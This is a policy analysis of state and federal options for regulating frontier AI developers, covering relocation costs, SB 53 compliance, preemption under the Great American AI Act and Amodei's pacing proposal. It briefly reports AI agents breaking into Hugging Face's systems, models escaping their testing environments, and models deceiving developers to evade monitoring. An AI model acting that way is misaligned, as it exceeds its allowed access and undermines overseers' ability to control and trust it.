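If a law applies to companies that do research in California, a company can avoid it by moving the research. How much it has to move depends on the law's wording. To get below the AI Safety Commission initiative's threshold of 100 frontier AI staff in the state, OpenAI would have had to move almost all its researchers. A rule that covered only training runs directed from California would be much easier to avoid, because a few dozen people could direct the run from Seattle or London.

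If a rule applies to any developer that sells to Californians, leaving the state doesn't avoid it. A developer in Texas would face the same rule as one in San Francisco, and could avoid it only by not selling the model in question to Californians.

### What a three-month delay would cost

Take a developer with revenue of $68 billion a year, which is Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Assume that a tenth of this, $6.8 billion, comes from California, and that a new model would immediately raise the company's sales by 10%. With the penalties and fees in the withdrawn initiative, its costs would be roughly:

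| Choice or charge | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Yearly assessment of 0.5% of Californian revenue | $34 million (the initiative capped it at $20 million) |
| Keep the new model from Californians for three months | $170 million |
| Defy a delay order for three months and pay the maximum fine | $340 million |
| Defy an order for a year and pay the maximum fine | $1.36 billion |
| Delay the new model everywhere for three months | $1.7 billion |
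| Stop all sales in California for a year | $6.8 billion |

The assessment is trivial for a company of this size. The initiative based the fine on Californian revenue during the violation, so it would reach the maximum of $1.36 billion only after a full year. A company that ignored a three-month delay would risk $340 million, a fifth of what it would lose by waiting. Even the full-year fine would be cheaper than waiting if the new model raised sales by more than 8%.

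Few large companies would openly break the law because of that calculation. The initiative also made executives personally liable, and the Legislative Analyst's Office noted that some private individuals and organizations could have sued to enforce it. A judge can also order a company to obey and punish it for contempt if it doesn't. If lawmakers relied on the fine alone, a company could in effect pay for permission to go ahead.

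The result depends heavily on the assumption that the new model would raise sales by 10%. If it raised them by only 1%, waiting would cost $170 million, and obeying would be cheaper than paying the three-month fine. Waiting would also save some computing costs. But customers who switched to a rival's better model might never come back. That risk would be much smaller if the state delayed the rivals too, which is a good argument for limiting the whole industry at once.

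Under a rule on sales, a company could keep the new model from Californians and release it everywhere else, at a tenth of the cost of delaying it for everyone. But it could lose customers, because an employer with offices in San Francisco and Chicago probably wants the same model in both and might choose a developer that can supply it. Losing a quarter of its Californian sales for a year would cost the company $1.7 billion, as much as delaying the model for everyone.

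### Threats to leave

OpenAI warned in August 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered that leaving would be pointless because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's warning was never tested.

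The following year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having such plans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he had told the attorney general that the company wouldn't threaten to leave. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic left after SB 53 became law, and Anthropic rented much more space in San Francisco. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to a stricter law, because SB 53 gave them hardly any reason to leave.

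Companies sometimes carry out threats to leave a state, but their engineers don't necessarily move with the headquarters. Elon Musk moved Tesla's headquarters from Palo Alto to Texas in 2021, after a dispute with local officials over pandemic closures. In 2023, Tesla opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. A California rule based on where a company's engineers work would still have applied to Tesla, unlike one based on its official address.

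Rich individuals can move more easily than laboratories. In late 2025, as a union campaigned for a one-time tax on billionaires, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved some of their personal business entities out of California, but Google stayed in Mountain View. Using tax returns, the economists Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu estimated that an extra 0.8% of the affected top earners left the year after California raised taxes on high earners in 2012. Voters made the 2012 increase permanent in November 2026, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026).

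A research limit would give companies a much stronger reason to move than a few points of income tax gives a household. Paying 2,000 researchers $500,000 each to relocate would cost a developer $1 billion, less than one three-month delay in the example above. But California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, so researchers who didn't want to move to Texas could join a nearby competitor. Losing a fifth of its best researchers could easily set a company back more than the delay would. Moving makes sense mainly for a developer that expects strict limits to last for years.

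### Products that companies have held back

Withholding a product is quicker than moving a laboratory, and technology companies have often done it. Illinois has a strict biometric data law that allows individuals to sue. Sony doesn't sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognizes faces. In 2018, Google didn't offer users in Illinois and Texas a feature that matched selfies to famous paintings. xAI's changes to Grok in Minnesota are a more recent example.

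European rules have affected larger AI products:

| Product | What the company did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked it in Italy in March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator | Returned after about four weeks with new privacy notices and age checks |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Google left the EU out of a wide release in May 2023 | Arrived in July |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple delayed it on European iPhones, blaming a competition law | Arrived about five months after the American release |
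| Llama 3.2 models that read images | Meta's 2024 license excluded developers based in the EU | Meta kept a similar exclusion for Llama 4 |

The EU has more than ten times California's population, but these companies still held products back from it. Most of the products were unavailable there for weeks or months, until the company made some changes or resolved its legal concerns. Llama is the exception, perhaps because Meta gives the models away and so loses little revenue by leaving out a region.

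Companies can also bargain by threatening to withhold their products. In April 2024, Google removed links to Californian news sites for a small share of its users in the state while lawmakers considered a bill to make it pay for news. That August, the bill's author dropped it in exchange for a fund for newsrooms, which Google and the state would both pay into. A frontier developer could similarly warn that Californians and their state agencies would not get its next model.

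No developer appears to have withheld a model from an American state because of a frontier safety law, though SB 53 gives developers little reason to.

### How developers have complied with SB 53

Anthropic published its SB 53 framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework describes how Anthropic handles risks from its frontier models everywhere, with no separate version for Californians. In this sense, the law's effect is national, or even global, because anyone can read the document.

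A developer can also use the same document to meet several governments' requirements. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI and secondarily on SB 53. This overlap makes compliance easier, but it also makes it hard to tell how much California's law changed what developers do. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

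It is less clear whether every developer has followed its own framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the model had reached that level without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when that risk was combined with long-range autonomy, and admitted that its wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. The founder of the Midas Project complained that the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

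OpenAI may well be right about what it meant. But if a company can decide what its promise means after releasing a model, the promise does little to restrain it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

The most serious incident of SB 53's first year came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and in August asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that stricter rules would also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That is plausible, but whatever its motives, a developer will find it harder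 to leave the state in protest over rules it asked for.

### Does a California rule spread?

Supporters of state action often cite the "California effect", the idea that companies adopt California's strict standards everywhere because running two systems is too expensive. The political scientist David Vogel coined the term. In an interview carried by Arizona Public Radio (2022), he gave vehicle emissions as his main example. Congress had let California set stricter emissions standards than the rest of the country.

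That permission did much to shape the history of car emissions. Federal law also lets other states adopt California's standards, and 14 states take part in its clean-car program, according to Resources. The National Academies' *Light-Duty-Vehicle Emissions Standards* describes California's 1990 low-emission program as the main state standard that others have copied. California has no comparable federal permission for AI, and the permission for cars proved fragile. In June 2025, President Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking it for several newer rules, including the plan to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. California sued over the resolutions.

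Other environmental rules have spread less. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) compared what industries in each state spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994. It found that California had at best a minor influence on other states, and that its immediate neighbors didn't appear to follow it.

A strict state rule can worsen the problem it targets in other states. In *Unintended Consequences*, the economists Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem simulated the greenhouse-gas limits that California and 13 other states planned for new cars. Federal law set an average for each carmaker's national fleet, so a company that sold cleaner cars in California could sell dirtier ones in other states and still meet the average. In the simulation, drivers also kept old cars for longer, and the two responses together canceled most of the reduction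 in emissions from new cars in the 14 states.

The best test of the California effect online is Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), which followed the privacy policies of 693 websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Google and Facebook had changed their policies for users everywhere. To see whether they were typical, Frankenreiter checked 150 randomly chosen American sites against nine of the law's requirements. By October 2018, 34.7% of the sites met most of the requirements for European users, but only 6.7% did so for Americans. Amazon, for example, rewrote its European policy but not its American one.

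The study measured what companies promised, not what they did with people's data, and it had no control group of sites that the law couldn't have affected. Companies may also find it easier to treat Europeans differently from Americans than Californians differently from Nevadans. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that online companies normally apply the strictest rule to everyone.

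For AI, this suggests that developers would often follow rules about a chatbot's behavior only in the state that imposes them. A condition on training, however, affects the one model that everyone uses, so the developer must either meet it everywhere or withhold the model from California. The California effect occurs only if the developer complies, which is likely for a $5 million safety test but doubtful for a three-month delay.

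### California's own weak points

California would be restraining an industry that helps pay for its schools and hospitals. *California Economy and Taxes* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) estimates that employers withhold about $14 billion a year in income tax on stock pay at ten large technology companies, or 13% of all income tax withholding. Stock pay at these companies accounted for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding in 2026. These figures leave out Anthropic, which recently went public. Californians also pay tax when they sell shares, and the State of California put their capital gains in 2025 at $287 billion, the second-highest total ever.

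Even with this money, the state expects a deficit of $2 billion by the end of the 2027–28 budget year. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) warns that the stock boom looks like a bubble, and that a crash would push yearly deficits above $30 billion, far more than the state's reserves could cover.

Opponents of AI limits will use these numbers, but a research cap is very different from a crash. If a cap reduced the ten companies' share prices by 10%, California would lose about $1.4 billion a year in withholding, less than half a percent of its budget. Several of the ten, such as Apple and Broadcom, don't depend on selling frontier models. The loss would last longer if researchers left. If 2,000 people who each earn $1 million a year moved to Texas, California would lose roughly $200 million a year in income tax, assuming a 10% rate.

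The political pressure may matter more than the sums, since Governor-elect Becerra must present his first budget in January, just as lawmakers start work on the AI bills. In *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, Walters (2026) describes politicians who want to be tough on AI while relying on gains in AI stocks. Voters are pushing them toward toughness. He cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

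California also needs people who can tell whether a developer is complying. Newsom's September order relied on outside experts even to study how a shutoff might work, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The withdrawn initiative would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year, partly to hire and keep technical specialists. With $15 million a year, the commission could have employed 30 specialists at $500,000 each. Frontier developers pay their best researchers far more than that and employ thousands of people. Thirty capable specialists could probably read safety reports critically and question the companies' tests, but tracking how five companies use computers in a dozen states would be much harder.

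Without this capacity, even a strict law might change little. A study of online tracking found that privacy laws without active regulators produced results close to those of no law at all, most clearly in Brazil, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*.

### Who would gain if California slowed its developers?

A limit on research in California alone would help competitors outside its reach. SpaceX could keep training models in Tennessee, Microsoft could work from Washington State, and Chinese developers would be unaffected. Google could give more of its frontier work to its researchers in London without closing anything in Mountain View. If Anthropic needed fewer rented chips for research, the data center's owner could offer them to a developer in Texas, and some of the research that California had prevented would happen there instead.

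A condition on sales would treat these companies more equally, but it would bind only those that wanted Californian customers. A Chinese developer with little business in the state could ignore it.

Supporters of state action reply that the people who build frontier models are hard to replace and that most of the leading American developers have many of them in California. This is true, and it gives the state more power over AI companies than over a warehouse company. Building an equally deep pool of researchers in Austin would take years. But the argument is strongest for a short limit, because the longer a strict limit lasts, the more reason developers have to build that pool elsewhere.

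Supporters also expect other states to copy California, leaving companies with fewer places to go. New York did so within three months of SB 53, and Illinois has a similar law. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice among the rules that call for private periodic reports, so a developer that moved from California to New York would still face disclosure requirements.

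However, New York copied California's approach only after dropping its own ban on risky releases. The record therefore shows that states will adopt the same disclosure law, but it provides little evidence about whether they would adopt the same limit on research.

Even if they did, it would matter which states they were. California, New York and Illinois together have about a fifth of the American population. If all three imposed the same condition on sales, withholding a model from them for three months would cost the company in the example about $310 million, still far less than delaying it everywhere. For a limit triggered by research, the important states are those where a laboratory might move. Texas, the most obvious destination, passed an AI law in 2025 that bans some intentional abuses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, but does not limit frontier research.

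## How does state action compare with federal regulation of frontier models?

A frontier developer that moves from California to Texas escapes some of California's rules, but it is still subject to federal law. Congress could write one rule for every American developer and for foreign companies that sell to Americans, but it hasn't. As of December 2026, the federal government restrains frontier AI mainly through export controls, and its safety testing is voluntary.

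### Powers that only the federal government has

Since 2022, the federal government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. California has no comparable way to slow a developer in Beijing.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, because it was worried about the model's cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models. No state appears to have forced a frontier model off the market.

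The episode shows that the federal government can already stop a release in an emergency, although Congress wrote the export laws for other products. Bullock calls the legal basis potentially questionable and objects that Anthropic got no due process. Officials also seemed to have no plan for such a case.

Federal testers can use classified information, such as intelligence on foreign hackers or weapons programs. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models by agreement with their developers. In 2025, it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. CAISI tests Chinese models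 without their developers' help, since anyone can download them. It can't order a developer to submit a model or delay a release.

The federal government can also negotiate with other countries. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and they need Congress's consent for other binding agreements with foreign governments. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help after an accident, but it wouldn't limit which AI models either country trains.

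Congress could also displace state AI laws, a power it has not yet used.

### What the Great American AI Act would require

The most detailed federal plan is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It uses SB 53's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue.

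The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a bill that would require much the same as SB 53: a safety plan from each large developer, a public report on every new frontier model, and prompt reports of critical safety incidents to CAISI.

The draft defines a catastrophe more broadly than state law does, because the harm would no longer have to result from a single incident. But its definition of a critical safety incident leaves out a model deceiving its developer to avoid controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. This omission is odd, given that models repeatedly escaped their testing environments in the same year.

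The federal draft goes beyond SB 53 mainly by requiring outside audits. Starting within a year of enactment, large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months to check whether they were following their safety plans and whether the plans were good enough. CAISI would license the auditors and could order another audit after a serious incident. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

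The consequences of a bad audit are less clear. Bullock points out that CAISI could penalize a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but the developer might not have to act on the auditor's findings. The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. In Illinois, developers will also choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock thinks only the fear of lawsuits will discourage them from hiring lenient ones. The federal system would instead depend on CAISI's willingness to revoke licenses.

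Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. A year-long violation could therefore cost $365 million, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a judge to order compliance. The summary lists no research cap, waiting period or power to stop a training run, so the draft covers disclosure and a fairly weak form of testing.

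### Which state measures would survive?

In return for these duties, the draft would restrict the states for three years. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), no state could establish, keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any AI model". The definition of development that Bullock quotes covers what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still enforce general laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws on how companies offer or use AI.

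No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so any prediction about how courts would read it is uncertain. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does and to ignore clever drafting. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned a California ban on butchering pigs that could no longer walk when they reached the slaughterhouse, and on selling their meat. A federal statute barred states from adding to federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate, but California argued that the statute didn't cover a ban on sales. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

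A sales ban does best under the Commerce Clause. California could probably defend one on models trained with more than a set amount of computing by comparing it to Proposition 12. But given *Harris*, the same ban would probably fail under the draft, because a developer that wanted Californian customers could comply only by changing how it trained its models.

An initiative would get no special protection. If the president signed the draft on 1 July 2027, the bar would last until 1 July 2030. The state then couldn't enforce limits on training approved by voters in November 2028 until about a year and a half after the vote. A developer might also argue that the measure was void from the start, because the draft forbids states to "establish" such laws. Sponsors could reduce that risk by having the limits begin after July 2030, though Congress might extend the bar before then.

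A procurement rule requiring an outside test of the model a state buys should survive a legal challenge, because it concerns the state's own purchase. A ban on buying from any company that trains very large models probably would not, because a court could treat it like Wisconsin's blacklist in *Gould*.

California would probably lose the power to require SB 53's safety plans and risk assessments, because they mostly concern work before deployment. It could argue that it can still require incident reports about released models. The practical loss would be small, since federal law would require nearly the same documents from developers.

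SB 27 would lose much more, and the draft contains nothing to replace the lost provisions. The cap on research computing covers training, so it would almost certainly be invalid. California would have a better argument for the waiting period, because the draft lets states regulate use and the wait limits how a company uses a finished model that it may already be selling. But the wait exists to slow the development of the next model, so a court that followed *Harris* would probably strike it down too.

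Only part of AB 1 would survive. An order to halt training and a required risk assessment before a model's first use would both clearly regulate development. An order to withdraw a released model from Californians would have a good chance of surviving as a rule on deployment.

The clause would also affect state laws well beyond frontier safety. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace California's AB 2013 on training data and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also displace some chatbot laws that protect children, if companies could comply only by retraining their models. He considers the draft the best federal framework so far, but harmful on balance unless Congress narrows the clause. He thinks a trade in which federal audits and disclosure replaced only the matching state rules would be very reasonable.

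The sponsors moved somewhat in that direction in July, when they turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt less state law and leave California more room for a research cap.

### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since.

President Trump can veto whatever the new Democratic majorities pass in the Congress that opens on 3 January 2027, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to push Congress toward light regulation.

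It could just as easily produce no law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House wants to remove burdensome state rules but has been skeptical of strict duties on companies. Many Democrats want the opposite. Their House commission on AI said that the House draft bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and the commission's view will carry more weight once its party runs the House. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress not to block state AI laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

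In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI. That result doesn't help Congress choose between strict and mild rules or decide what to leave to the states.

A frontier AI law therefore looks unlikely in the first half of 2027, though another serious incident could change that. Trahan has said she agreed to support the draft because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. If something does pass, the most likely compromise seems to be disclosure and audit requirements with narrow preemption.

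### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei published a much stricter plan on 30 November. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's position has hardened quickly. In June he called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve. He still rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

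A 90-day wait would limit a company to at most about four generations of much stronger models a year, each helping to build the next, however fast the AI did its research. Amodei's version would require lawmakers to define "much stronger", whereas SB 27's wait depends on when a model's weights last changed. Under Amodei's version, a developer might avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, unless the law added them together.

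Amodei would also let the states go further than Congress in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" on safety regulation. SB 27 could then operate alongside the federal law. Amodei adds that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits when it has been careless.

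### Capture, caution and a ban

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". In October, Sacks had criticized a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. The bill set its frontier-model threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

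Sacks has a point about the threshold, because startups will eventually be able to afford training runs of that size as computing gets cheaper. Congress could solve this by adding a spending test like the $1 billion one in SB 27.

Capture by the company proposing the slowdown is harder to rule out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. An equal waiting period for all developers would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. The delay would also cost Anthropic sales, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. But Congress should be wary of letting Anthropic, or any other developer, choose the thresholds and the evaluators.

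According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the leading companies didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. His reply overlooks the risk that a company that slows down could fall behind its rivals, and that companies that agree to slow down together could face an antitrust suit.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that the plan would not slow AI development enough. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If he is right about how many years are needed, no domestic law, state or federal, will be enough on its own.

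Some members of Congress want to go further than Amodei. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes some of the bill's provisions as among the most radical in the history of American legislation. Trump will almost certainly not sign the bill.

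An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would forbid developers to deploy advanced systems unless they take part in testing by the Energy Department. But mandatory testing can be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block one, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could run the tests itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

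### Four routes compared

| | California initiative | California procurement ban | California statute | Federal statute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Developers that work or sell in California | Companies that want the state's business | Developers that work or sell in California | All American developers, and foreign ones that sell in the US |
| Strongest step of restraint | Stopping | Testing, since developers can refuse anything costlier | Stopping | Stopping, nationwide |
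| Earliest effective date | December 2028, or late 2027 after a special election | Early 2027, by order of the governor | April 2027 if urgent, otherwise usually January 2028 | On the president's signature, in 2027 at the earliest |
| Ease of amendment | Hard, unless the text lets lawmakers change it | Easy, by a new order | Fairly easy, by a majority of each house and the governor | Hard, because of the Senate and the veto |
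| Main legal risk | Commerce Clause now, preemption later | A court treats it as regulation or retaliation | Commerce Clause now, preemption later | Free speech, and courts that read agencies' powers narrowly |

Of the four options, a federal statute has by far the widest reach and the least legal risk, but its effective date is the least certain because it depends on a president and a Congress that disagree.

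### The case for one national rule

In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, warns that a patchwork of fifty state laws would help China catch up. State laws on frontier safety have so far created little of that patchwork, since much the same paperwork can probably satisfy California, New York and Illinois.

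The argument for a single rule would be much stronger if states began to limit research. If California and New York both capped research computing but counted it differently, a developer might have to keep two sets of records for the same machines and rearrange its work to satisfy both caps. The case for a single rule is therefore strongest for caps and delays. The Great American AI Act would stop states from imposing caps or delays but would not impose any itself.

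Expertise is a better argument for federal disclosure and audit rules. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but Bullock notes that the law gives no agency explicit power to define that standard. In California, xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a safety plan that describes its practices only in general terms. Under the federal draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such plans. The department has decades of experience writing complicated rules, which state agencies can't easily match.

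But Commerce might not use that power. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If Congress barred state rules and Commerce then wrote weak ones, the country could have less protection than before. The draft would let state attorneys general seek injunctions, but that would help only where a developer had broken a federal rule.

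National security favors federal control of the most sensitive tests. A state office without access to the intelligence services shouldn't design experiments on biological weapons. But national security is a much weaker reason to stop California from asking for incident reports. Federal officials can also misuse their power over developers. Judge Lin, for example, ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic.

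### The case for state action

States have acted faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In August 2026, The Center Square reported that no federal framework had left committee in either chamber. This difference in speed is Bullock's main worry about the three-year bar. If Congress passed the draft and then stalled, models in 2029 would be much more capable but still governed by rules from 2026.

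States can also try different approaches. California began with disclosure, Illinois added outside audits, and the federal draft would add licenses for the auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois's audits haven't started, so nobody knows yet whether they will find anything useful.

The best evidence for state action is its effect on Congress. Bullock found that the federal draft takes some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. The main thresholds and reporting deadlines also match. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that many of the state efforts "reflect serious work", but argued that AI's risks don't stop at state lines.

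State laws also gave Congress something to bargain over. Obernolte had supported the failed 2025 moratorium, which offered almost no federal rules in return. He then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and had to offer real federal duties to get Trahan's support. If the states had passed nothing, he would have had much less reason to offer them. SB 27 could have a similar effect before it restrains anyone, since a developer that expects a California research cap may prefer a milder federal one. The risk for the bill's supporters is that the developer might instead lobby for preemption alone.
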